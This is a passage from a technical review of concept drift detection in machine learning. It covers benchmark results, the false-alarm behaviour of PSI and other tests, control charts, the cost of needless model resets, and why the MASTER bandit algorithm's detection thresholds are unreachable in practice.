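The electricity data probably do contain shifts. A tree that learned only from the first tenth of the records was right 43.5% of the time on the rest, below the 58% from always forecasting DOWN. A tree that kept learning, without resets, avoided most of this loss of accuracy. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign that the inputs changed more than their relation to the label did. If so, most of the old records remained valid examples, so a reset discarded them for little reason.

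### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the problem extends beyond one unsuitable dataset. A detector has to compare samples from different periods, and the choice of periods affects whether a shift appears and what it looks like.

Their example is a quantity whose mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 periods, with a noise standard deviation of 1. If the climb is steady and a detector cuts the periods into two parts, the averages of the parts differ by 5, half the real change, wherever the cut falls. With a cut after period 90, the newer part averages 9.5, close to the current level, but the older part mixes very different conditions. With a cut after period 10, the older part describes the original level well, but the newer part describes the current level badly. Either comparison could trigger an alarm that suggests a sudden break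 at the cut, although the data contain only a gradual drift.

Daily cycles cause a similar ambiguity. A detector that compares twelve-hour windows of electricity prices may report a shift every time night turns into day, while one that compares whole weeks would report no change. Both results describe the samples correctly, so the operator has to decide which one matters for the forecast.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection "ill-posed", mainly because an operator can rarely check whether an alarm was correct, since real records seldom include the dates on which the underlying process changed. Accuracy is not a reliable substitute for those dates. It can rise after a reset for other reasons, and it can hold steady when the distribution changes if the best decision stays the same.

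The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. A cut can misrepresent a shift, but some cuts are more informative than others. ADWIN tries many cuts for this reason, and for a single large break, the difference between the data before and after the cut is clearest when the cut is close to the true date. The lack of verified dates is harder to overcome, because no calculation on the same records can supply them.

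### Periodic resets and batch forests

Gower-Winter and colleagues then compared 22 methods, all with default settings, on 11 datasets, including electricity prices, weather, typing rhythms and images of buildings. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, the simpler models started again from scratch. Another version reset the model at fixed intervals regardless of the data, every 60 records for most datasets.

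The results for naive Bayes show when detection is useful. This simple classifier treats the inputs as independent once the label is known. The insect data in the table come from Souza and colleagues, who recorded insects' flight with sensors and arranged the records so that conditions changed in known ways at known times. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Data | Repeat last label | No resets | Reset every 60 | DDM | ADWIN |
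|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 25.0 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Insects, incremental changes | 15.9 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 52.6 |

On the electricity data, resetting the model every 30 hours without looking at its errors worked better than either detector. The best versions of D3 and IBDD, two detectors that monitor only the inputs, did slightly better still, with accuracies of 86.6% and 86.7%. On the insect data, repeating the last label helped little, and both detectors did much better than periodic resets. This is good evidence for detectors, although it comes from a paper critical of them. They helped most where shifts were known to exist and labels did not simply repeat.

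The choice of model mattered more than the choice of detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and took the median rank. An adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that replaces trees after alarms, ranked 2nd. An online forest without a detector ranked 3rd, and the best combinations of a simple model and a detector ranked 9th.

Ordinary random forests also did well. The researchers retrained these batch learners from scratch every 50 records in most datasets, every 500 in the insect data and every 5,000 in the forest data. The version trained on only the latest interval had a median rank of 4th, and the version trained on all the records so far had a median rank of 3rd.

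The two versions received new data on the same schedule, so the difference between them shows the effect of forgetting. The version that kept everything was more accurate on eight of the 11 datasets. The exceptions were electricity and the two insect datasets, where known changes had made some old records misleading. The test did not include intermediate memory lengths, which might have done better than either extreme.

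The online forests had been able to learn after every record. When Gower-Winter and colleagues restricted them to the batch forests' schedule, one of the two batch forests was the most accurate on each of the 11 datasets, though an operator would not have known in advance which one to use. On the electricity data, the adaptive forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, slightly below the 81.9% of the batch forest trained on the latest records. Much of the adaptive forest's earlier advantage on these data therefore came from receiving outcomes sooner.

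Detectors can still be useful despite these results, as Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining on a growing record requires storage and computing time that some systems lack. A detector could also help an operator understand where and how conditions are changing, but one that outputs only yes or no gives little information about either.

### Benchmarks with known shifts

Researchers can verify alarms by creating the shifts themselves. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* does this with seven real datasets, including the electricity prices. Each trial shuffles the records, picks a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and alters all the records after it. Shuffling breaks up runs of the same label and removes any existing shifts. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and kind of shift, and tuned each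 detector's settings on the six datasets not being tested.

An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a set number of records after a shift (2,500 for electricity). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall measures how completely the detector finds the shifts. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table shows average F1 scores for abrupt shifts. SEED works like ADWIN but groups records into blocks. The version of ABCD in the last column monitors only the inputs.

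| Change made to the data | DDM | ADWIN | SEED | ABCD on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label replaced by another | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Inputs swapped with one another | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| One label made rarer | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| High values of one input removed | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

ABCD almost always found swapped inputs but missed replaced labels entirely, because replacing a label does not change the inputs. The two classic detectors scored low on every kind of shift. With gradual shifts, DDM had a high recall of 0.69 to 0.89, but only 4% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

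Scores are low partly because each trial contains only one shift. Suppose a detector finds the shift in the electricity data but also raises a false alarm every 5,000 records. Over 45,312 records, it would raise about nine false alarms, giving it a precision of 10% and an F1 score of 0.18. Because the data are half-hourly, that is one false alarm about every 15 weeks, which some operators would accept if a reset did little damage.

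Changing labels is also an odd test for electricity prices. The procedure replaces one label with the other, and because there are only two, every record after the shift has the same label. A model that keeps learning can soon predict that label correctly, so its error rate may fall again before the detector reacts. ADWIN scored 0.19 when monitoring a Hoeffding tree and 0.68 with an OzaBoost ensemble. DDM scored 0.06 and 0.40, respectively.

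*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) examines this dependence on the model more closely. In one simulation with gradual shifts, DDM raised a false alarm about once in 238,000 records when it monitored naive Bayes, and it missed 70% of the shifts. When it monitored a Hoeffding tree on the same data, it raised a false alarm about once in 1,400 records and missed 40% of the shifts. A detector's score on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

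For their main comparison, they therefore gave all ten detectors the errors of the same simple classifier, in nine configurations. It divides the inputs into cells and forecasts the most common recent label in each cell. The 16 datasets, some simulated and some from the insect recordings, all have known shifts. Iovine and colleagues count further alarms soon after a correct one as repeats rather than false alarms, and summarise performance as

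share of shifts found × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − relative delay).

The relative delay is the average delay divided by the longest delay allowed. A detector that finds 80% of shifts, with 25% false alarms and a relative delay of 30%, scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42.

No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most shifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Its overall score varied considerably with the classifier's configuration. Most detectors did worse on gradual shifts than on abrupt ones. All of them used default settings, so tuning could change their ranking.

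Researchers can use these benchmarks to verify alarms, but only for shifts that have been created or recorded. Shuffled electricity prices, for example, have no daily cycle, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often a detector would mistake that cycle for a shift. Even a correct alarm can prompt a harmful reset if the shift is smaller than the critical size.

An operator who has the data in its original order, but no record of when it shifted, can still test whether the timing of alarms matters. The operator runs one copy of the model that resets whenever the detector raises an alarm, and several copies that reset at random times, equally often on average. If the first copy is no more accurate than the others, the detector's timing did not improve the forecasts.

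## Monitoring data that have not changed: false alarms and what they cost

Real records rarely show whether an alarm was correct, so *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changes. It uses the Adult Income dataset, which contains census records for about 30,000 people with 14 features, such as age. Each day's batch is a random sample from the records that also serve as the reference, so every alarm is false.

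The study compares five detectors, all of which monitor only the inputs:

- The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values of a feature into ten bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the reference. It raises an alarm at 0.2, a common limit in industry.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a feature.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the features together and tests whether records resemble their own sample more than the other one.
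- Least-squares density difference (LSDD) also uses all the features and estimates the difference between the two probability densities.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records. It raises an alarm if the classifier ranks a random pair correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

KS, MMD and LSDD use a 5% significance level, so a single daily test should give a false alarm on 1.5 days out of 30 on average. The table shows the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

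| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

### Why PSI depends on the batch size

Let p_i be the share of reference records in bin i and q_i the share of the day's records. The index is

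PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i).

When the shares are close, the logarithm is roughly (q_i − p_i)/p_i, so each bin contributes about (q_i − p_i)²/p_i. In a random batch of n records, q_i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/n. Each bin therefore contributes (1 − p_i)/n on average, and the sum over all bins is

(number of bins − 1)/n.

With ten bins and no change in the data, the index averages 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the limit of 0.2, and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

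By the same approximation, a single feature exceeds the limit on 35% of days with batches of 50. If the features were independent and any of them could raise an alarm, alarms would occur on 99.8% of days, as in the simulation. But with batches of 100, the approximation gives alarms on about 7 days out of 30, far fewer than the 29 that Singh found.

Rare values may explain the difference. Suppose a bin holds 2% of the reference records. A batch of 100 has a 13% chance of missing that bin, compared with 2% for a batch of 200. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, software typically replaces a zero share with a small one. If that share is 0.0001, the empty bin adds 0.105 to the index, more than half the limit.

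An operator can combine four daily batches of 50 into one of 200, but may then have to wait several days for an alarm. The operator could also set the limit by batch size. For one false alarm per 1,000 tests of a feature, the approximation gives a limit of 27.9/n, which is 0.56 for a batch of 50 and 0.14 for a batch of 200. Rare values would still be a problem, and fixing that requires fewer or wider bins.

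### Fourteen tests a day

Testing many features multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If 14 independent tests each have a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one alarm that day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 0.05/14, or 0.0036, and the daily chance of a false alarm to about 5%. That still means a false alarm every 20 days on average, because the correction accounts for the number of features but not the number of days. For one false alarm a year, each test would need a level of about 0.0002. The versions of MMD and LSDD in this study could not work at that level, because they calculate p-values by shuffling the records between the two samples 100 times, which gives results only in steps of about 1%.

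KS, MMD and LSDD raised fewer alarms than this arithmetic implies. In 1,500 simulated days per detector, totalled over all ten batch sizes, KS raised 11 alarms, MMD 9 and LSDD 17, whereas even a single test at 5% should have raised about 75. Singh does not state how the KS results for separate features combine into one alarm.

The paper's text also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its appendix lists identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size. It gives the corrected level as about 0.007 instead of 0.0036. The three detectors raised alarms on 0.6% to 1.1% of days, much closer to the corrected level of 0.7% than to the uncorrected 5%, so both sets of counts may come from the corrected tests. The preprint is small, with one dataset and five runs. Its PSI result agrees with the theory at least in direction, but its figures can't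 be used to measure how much the correction helps.

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) is a larger comparison that includes detectors that monitor a model's errors. It uses three simulated datasets and two real ones with documented shifts. In the New South Wales electricity data, the shift came on 2 May 1997, when new wholesale trade between states began. ADWIN raised its first alarm in the correct week with all five classifiers it monitored. DDM did equally well with three of the classifiers but gave a false alarm in every earlier week with the other two. Most of the other detectors also gave false alarms in every earlier week.

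The second real dataset records flight delays, which follow a different pattern on Friday through Sunday than on other days. Most detectors raised a false alarm on both days tested before Friday. Among the detectors that also caught the shift, ADWIN with naive Bayes had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 50%.

These rates are very coarse because only about two batches precede the shift in each dataset. The 50% rate for flights is one false alarm in two days. The reference data for flights also came only from a Monday and a Tuesday, so Wednesday's flights may really have differed from them. The main advantage of Singh's smaller study is that its random batches rule out that possibility.

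### Control charts

A significance level sets how often a single test gives a false alarm. For continuous monitoring, fixing the average time between false alarms, called ARL₀ (average run length), is more useful. As Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) explain in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, five alarms in 500 records mean little if the detector gives a false alarm every 100 records on average, but they are strong evidence of change if it gives one every 5,000.

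Their control chart follows a classifier's recent error rate by exponential forgetting. Let X_t be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct forecast. The chart updates

Z_t = 0.8Z_(t−1) + 0.2X_t,

which has a memory length of 5. It raises an alarm when Z_t exceeds the long-run error rate p by L standard deviations of Z_t. To choose L, Ross and colleagues simulate records without a change and find the value that gives the desired ARL₀. They repeat this for many error rates and fit a curve, so the chart can adjust L as its estimate of p changes.

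With an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of Z_t settles at 0.1. The paper's curve then gives an L of 2.15 and an alarm limit of 0.32 for an ARL₀ of 100, and an L of 3.36 and a limit of 0.44 for an ARL₀ of 400. If Z_t starts at 0.1, two errors in a row trigger an alarm at the lower limit, while the higher limit takes three. When the error rate jumps to 50%, the average path of Z_t crosses the lower limit after four records and the higher limit after nine.

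The published curve for an ARL₀ of 1,000 gives an L of 1.91 at the same error rate, which is lower than the L for an ARL₀ of 100. This cannot be right, because rarer false alarms require a higher limit. An operator should repeat the simulation before using the curve.

Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, recall a classical result about the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay in the cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, which adds up the evidence for a change. At each step, the detector adds the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is after the change than before, and it resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The average time between false alarms is at least about e^h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h.

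| Time between false alarms | Limit h | Delay for a shift of 1σ | Delay for a shift of 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observations | 6.9 | 14 | 345 |
| 1,000,000 observations | 13.8 | 28 | 690 |

The table is for a shift in the mean of independent normal observations. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, but when the delay is already 345 observations, doubling it means waiting for another 345. The result also holds only if the operator knows the size of the shift in advance.

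Ross and colleagues tested ARL₀ values of 100 and 600 on two simulated problems in which the class labels swapped. When the swap came after 50 records, a linear classifier was right 63% of the time on one problem and 79% on the other with the more sensitive chart (ARL₀ of 100), and 59% and 77% with the less sensitive one. When the swap came after 200 records, which allowed more time for false alarms, accuracy with the two charts differed by at most one percentage point.

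On the electricity data, the most sensitive chart gave the best accuracy, which Ross and colleagues take as a sign that the data change often. This is weak evidence, because Žliobaitė found that random alarms also improved accuracy on these data.

### The cost of a needless reset

Suppose a model has estimated a mean from 1,000 good observations, and a false alarm makes it discard all but the latest 20. The variance of the estimate rises 50-fold, from σ²/1,000 to σ²/20. The difference shrinks as new data arrive, but over the next 1,000 forecasts the extra squared error adds up to about 3.3σ².

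A regression loses more accuracy because it has to estimate several coefficients from the same 20 observations. With d coefficients, n observations and independent normal inputs, the expected extra error is σ²d/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance. For ten coefficients, cutting the data from 1,000 observations to 20 makes this error 110 times as large.

If an operator resets a model after every alarm, frequent alarms keep it from building up training data again. In Singh's simulation, with 50 records a day, a model reset after every PSI alarm would have been trained on 50 records after a month instead of 1,500.

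A sensitive detector makes sense when the operator expects large breaks, but small breaks rarely justify many false alarms. With 1,000 old observations in the average, an undetected break of one standard deviation adds about σ² to the squared error at each step. The false alarm above therefore adds as much error as detecting that break three steps later. For a break of 0.2 standard deviations, the equivalent delay is nearly 90 steps.

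### What to keep after an alarm

A predictor can keep its old data after an alarm. Mahmood and colleagues compared discarding, keeping and capping old samples in simulations of interference between radio transmitters. Their predictor sets an upper bound that the next interference value should stay below 99% of the time. It sorts current interference into 15 levels and learns from past data what tends to follow each level.

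After an alarm, all three versions redraw the boundaries between levels using recent data. The first then discards the samples from before the estimated change. The second keeps all the old samples and sorts them into the new levels, and the third also sorts them but keeps at most 1,000 per level. The table also includes a predictor that has no detector and regularly refits to all the data with the original levels. The forecast loss is 0.99 per unit when the bound is too low and 0.01 per unit when it is too high. This is similar to the nurse cost, but with a more extreme penalty for shortages.

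| Method | No change | Transmitters double | Signals gradually triple | Transmitters halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, all data | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| Discard old samples | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| Keep up to 1,000 per level | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.023 |
| Keep all, in new levels | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.023 |

When the data did not change, the detector raised about five false alarms in each run of 20,000 samples. Discarding old samples doubled the predictor's loss, and interference exceeded the bound 2.6% of the time instead of 1.3%. When the predictor kept the old samples, the false alarms did almost no harm, because the new boundaries were close to the old ones.

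Discarding the old samples did worse than having no detector in each of these four tests. After the three real changes, discarding them saved transmission capacity by setting lower bounds, but the bounds failed more often. Redrawing the levels was useful because the old boundaries put most of the new data into a few levels. The old samples still helped to estimate rare high values.

The cap made little difference to the loss, but it limits how long old samples can mislead the predictor. In a separate check, without a cap, 43% of the samples were still from before the change after 2,000 new ones had reached a level. With the cap, all the old samples are gone by the time 1,000 new ones have arrived.

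These simulations use a task that particularly favours keeping data. Estimating a 99th percentile directly takes at least 100 observations per level, and most levels would have fewer after a reset. For a mean, data from before a break can do more harm than good if the break exceeds the critical size.

### How much new data to wait for

An operator who decides to start again can either retrain at once and get a noisy model, or wait for more data and keep using an outdated one. For a mean with a long earlier record, the critical-size formula gives a wait of about σ²/δ² observations, or 25 for a break of 0.2 standard deviations.

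For more complex models, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER. It takes the alarm as correct and looks for a stable pattern in the new data, without training the actual model:

1. Find earlier observations since the alarm that resemble the current one, and use what followed them to predict the next observation with a simple regression.
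2. Repeat this with seven settings, from equal weights for all the earlier observations to weights concentrated on the closest matches.
3. Add each setting's error to its running total.
4. Retrain once the total error never rises as the weights become more concentrated, provided that there are enough close matches.

Close matches improve the prediction only if similar conditions lead to similar outcomes and the new data contain enough examples. With d measured quantities, the weighted observations must be equivalent to at least 3(d + 1) equally weighted ones. For five sensors in a car, the minimum is 18.

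Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on fixed amounts of data and with a model that updated continuously and never restarted. The table shows mean squared errors for a small neural network, with ADWIN raising the alarms.

| Data | CALIPER | 128 records | 512 records | 2,048 records | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 7.11 | 9.89 | 23.89 | 11.05 | 412.61 |
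| Chemical plant | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 3.70 |
| Car sensors | 2.09 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 2.08 | 2.41 |
| Chaotic systems | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 71.75 |

The best fixed number of records for retraining varied between datasets, and a bad choice could greatly increase the error. For human motion, retraining on 512 records gave more than three times CALIPER's error.

The paper's claim that CALIPER consistently matches or exceeds the best fixed amount is somewhat generous. Across four types of model and the four datasets, again with ADWIN, CALIPER had a lower average squared error than all three fixed amounts in 8 of 16 cases. In the other eight, its error was at most 16% higher than that of the best fixed amount, which an operator could not have identified in advance. Continuous updates also did better than CALIPER in several cases, including two types of model on the chemical plant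 data.

CALIPER does not account for how well the old model still works. After a false alarm, it would wait for enough data and then replace a good model with one trained on less data. Waiting means the replacement does less harm, but does not prevent it.

### Letting the old model compete

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether to keep the old model after an alarm. Data arrive in chunks, and after each alarm the method runs three models side by side for several chunks: the old model unadapted, one adapted to the chunk that raised the alarm, and one adapted as if the alarm had come a chunk earlier.

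The most accurate model stays in use, and the result can also change the alarm threshold. If the unadapted model is the most accurate, the alarm was probably false, so the threshold rises to just above the value that triggered it. If the model with the earlier adaptation is the most accurate, the threshold falls to the detector's value one chunk before the alarm. Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

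In an example with flight delays, a standard detector raised 36 alarms, and the classifier was right 48.6% of the time, worse than chance. With the adjusted threshold, the detector raised three alarms, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 58.3%.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the best sequence of thresholds does at least as well as the best fixed threshold. This is true almost by definition, because a sequence can keep the same value throughout. The proof does not show that their method finds a good sequence. The comparison can also be misleading if it covers too few records.

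The method also doesn't prevent all the harm from a false alarm. The newly adapted model makes the forecasts for the first chunk after an alarm, before any comparison has taken place. An operator could use the old model for that chunk instead, but would then respond to a real break one chunk later.

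## Shifts that are missed: a detector that does not fire

Raising a detector's alarm limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time between a shift and the alarm. If the limit is too high, the alarm never comes. This happened with MASTER, an algorithm designed to adapt to change without being told how much to expect (Wei and Luo, 2021, *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*).

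MASTER is for bandits and reinforcement learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. In reinforcement learning, each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. A demand forecaster sees the outcome whatever it forecast, but a bandit learner gets no data on arms it has stopped choosing, so it can miss an improvement in one of them.

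### Copies at several time scales

MASTER is a wrapper. It takes a learning algorithm designed for stable conditions and decides when to restart it:

1. Divide time into blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and run one copy of the learner for the whole of each block.
2. Divide the block into shorter intervals of every length that is a power of two. In each interval, start an extra copy with a probability that is lower for shorter intervals.
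3. At each step, let the copy with the shortest current interval choose and learn, while the others pause.
4. After each step, run two tests on the results. If either test detects a change, discard all the copies and start again.

The probabilities depend on ρ(t), an upper limit on the learner's average regret, or lost reward, after t steps in stable conditions. A block of 1,024 steps contains 16 intervals of 64 steps. If ρ(t) is 1/√t, the smallest value the theory allows, each interval has a one in four chance of getting its own copy.

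Every copy also keeps a deliberately optimistic estimate of the best reward available. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.3, so the main copy has settled on A. If B improves to 0.9, the main copy may miss the change, but a new short copy tries both arms and receives rewards above the main copy's estimate. The improvement test checks for this. If A instead falls to 0.2, rewards drop below the estimate, and the shortfall test checks for that.

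Wei and Luo state that, in most of the settings they consider, MASTER's dynamic regret over T steps with L stable stretches is of order √(LT). No method can improve on this order, even if it is given L.

### Thresholds that no reward can reach

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the constants that this order leaves out. Both tests allow for noise through a margin,

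6(log₂T + 1) log(T/δ) ρ(t),

where t is the length of the period tested and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The improvement test requires a difference of nine margins, and the shortfall test requires three. The constants in the thresholds are therefore 9 × 6 = 54 and 3 × 6 = 18.

Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference each test measures cannot exceed 1. The table shows the lowest possible thresholds, calculated with ρ(t) = 1/√t, δ close to 1 and a test that covers the whole horizon (the planned number of steps, T).

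| Horizon | Improvement test | Shortfall test |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 34.6 | 11.5 |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 million | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a horizon of 100,000 steps, the improvement in arm B would have to be more than 34 times the largest possible reward.

Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the detection mechanism is ineffective for horizons up to at least 1.24 billion steps, or 39 years at one decision per second. That limit applies only to the improvement test. By the same formula, the shortfall test could raise an alarm from about 80 million steps, so their conclusion is somewhat too strong for the mechanism as a whole.

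Less generous assumptions raise the limits. The theory requires δ to shrink as the horizon grows, and with δ = 1/T the improvement test needs about 6.8 billion steps. If the measured difference can't exceed 0.1, it needs 313 billion. For a bandit with two arms and the ρ that Wei and Luo propose, the figure is 143 billion.

### What an optimal order promises

The regret bound has the same problem. Wei and Luo's bound for a single block includes the margin multiplied by 4T and by 60T log(T/δ). Even if conditions never change and every other term is left out, this comes to at least

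24(log₂T + 1) log(T) √T (1 + 15 log T).

The 24 is 4 × 6, and the 15 is 60/4. For T = 100,000, √T is only about 316, but the full expression is about 267 million. A learner can lose at most one unit of reward per step, so its regret over T steps can't exceed T. The bound stays above this trivial limit until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴.

An optimal order describes only how the bound grows. If the horizon becomes four times as long and the number of changes stays the same, the bound roughly doubles, ignoring logarithms. The order does not show how large the regret is at a given horizon, or how long the horizon must be before the bound is useful. The guarantee for MELO had a milder form of this weakness. A useless bound does not prove that an algorithm performs badly, because actual regret can be far below it.

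An optimal order doesn't require a working detector either. Gerogiannis and colleagues built a baseline that restarts a bandit algorithm at random, with a probability of roughly the square root of the frequency of changes. If conditions change every 10,000 steps on average, it restarts about every 100 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This baseline has the optimal order for bandits whose changes come at random, but it needs the frequency of changes as an input.

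### Experiments with quickest-change detectors

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with minimizing detection delay for a given limit on false alarms. Its methods include CUSUM and the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test. The GLR test splits a record in two at each possible point and measures how much better two means explain the data than one.

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared MASTER with bandit algorithms that restart after a GLR alarm. Each run had five arms and up to 100,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 4,000 runs. In the easier problem, each change moved the average reward of a random number of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the harder one, each change made the worst arm the best by only 0.005 to 0.05 and left the other arms the same. The table shows the average number of alarms when the changes were evenly spaced. The GLR algorithm also tries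 every arm regularly to collect data for the test.

| Number of changes | 10 | 101 | 1,000 | 3,163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTER, both problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLR, easier problem | 8.3 | 69 | 137 | 98 |
| GLR, harder problem | 1.2 | 22 | 84 | 148 |

MASTER never raised an alarm, as expected from the arithmetic. In the easier problem, its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random every 20 steps on average. It was also consistently higher than that of the random baseline that knew how often changes occurred. Without working tests, only the random short copies help MASTER adapt.

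The GLR algorithms had the lowest regret overall, but they missed many changes. Even if every alarm was correct, the algorithm in the table missed at least 86% of the 1,000 changes in the easier problem. With 3,163 changes, one came every 32 steps, which left too few observations to detect most of them. In the harder problem, the algorithm missed at least 88% of ten widely spaced changes, but each miss initially added no more than 0.05 to the regret per step.

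An operator could lower MASTER's thresholds to fit a realistic horizon. The proof would then no longer bound how often the tests restart the learner by mistake, and the guarantee was the main reason for using MASTER.

### Replacements and a disputed proof

The same group later proposed its own wrapper in *DAL* (2025), which looks for changes in the rewards themselves instead of violations of a regret bound. A later version, in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of bandit. It combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and forced exploration, which tries a fixed set of arms at regular intervals.

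For n rewards from one arm, its GLR test calculates the following for every cut k:

k·kl(m₁, m) + (n − k)·kl(m₂, m).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average rewards before and after the cut, and m is the average of all n rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which measures how poorly a mean of q fits data with a mean of p. The test raises an alarm if the largest value reaches log(n^(3/2)√T).

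Suppose an arm succeeds 50% of the time in its first 1,000 trials and 70% of the time afterwards, with a horizon of 100,000. Ignoring chance, the alarm comes about 248 trials after the change. If the success rate rises only to 55%, the statistic can never exceed 5, however many new trials follow, while the alarm limit is already above 16. A detector can therefore miss a small shift permanently if too few trials came before it to estimate the old rate precisely.

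The guarantee for this wrapper therefore requires changes that are large enough and far enough apart. Its proof also uses only the rewards from forced exploration, which the prescribed schedule makes very rare. With ten arms to monitor and a horizon of 50,000 steps, the formula schedules rounds of exploration about 166,000 steps apart. Each arm would then get one forced trial in the whole run, so the version in the proof, like MASTER, could not raise an alarm.

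In experiments with a finite number of arms, the researchers therefore use a variant that also tests the rewards from the bandit algorithm's own choices. They report lower losses than competing methods across nine kinds of bandit problem, in runs with about 9, 76 or 660 changes. The advantage was smallest when changes were frequent, because the detector missed more of them. In two of three tests with random drift, a method that gradually forgets old data did better once the drift was fast enough, though that method was given the total amount of change.

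In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) propose a similar wrapper for reinforcement learning and calculate that MASTER's tests would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes in problems with a finite list of situations and actions. They also claim that the proof of MASTER's regret bound contains an error. The proof calculates the probability that MASTER starts an extra copy, given that a certain event has occurred, but it uses the original probability even though the event changes it. They argue that dropping the condition does not repair the step, partly because a restart can end a block early.

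If they are right, Wei and Luo's bound currently has no valid proof, although it may still be true. The claim comes from researchers with a competing method. Wei and Luo appear not to have published a reply, and no one independent appears to have confirmed the claim. The earlier finding about the thresholds doesn't depend on this claim, since anyone can check the arithmetic from the published constants.

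### Predictors that absorb the shift

A detector with a sensible threshold can also miss a shift when it monitors the errors of a predictor that keeps learning. As the predictor adapts, its errors return to normal and the evidence of the shift fades.

Under exponential forgetting, the bias left by a shift of size δ shrinks to δγ^k after k new observations. With normal noise, each error adds on average its squared bias, divided by 2σ², to the log odds in favour of a shift. Ignoring noise in the forecast itself, the total evidence that the errors can ever provide is

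δ²/(2σ²(1 − γ²)).

For a shift of one standard deviation, the table compares this total with the CUSUM limit of 6.9, which allows one false alarm per 1,000 observations.

| Predictor | Total evidence | Observations until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | unlimited | 14 |
| Memory length of 100 | 25.1 | 16 |
| Memory length of 20 | 5.1 | never |

With the short memory, the detector would raise an alarm only by chance, but the shift also adds little error to the forecasts. The extra squared error equals the squared bias, and the evidence is this extra error divided by 2σ². For the evidence to reach a limit of 6.9, the shift would have to cause 13.8σ² of extra squared error, and with a memory length of 20 it causes only 10.3σ² in total.

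### Long memory in electricity demand

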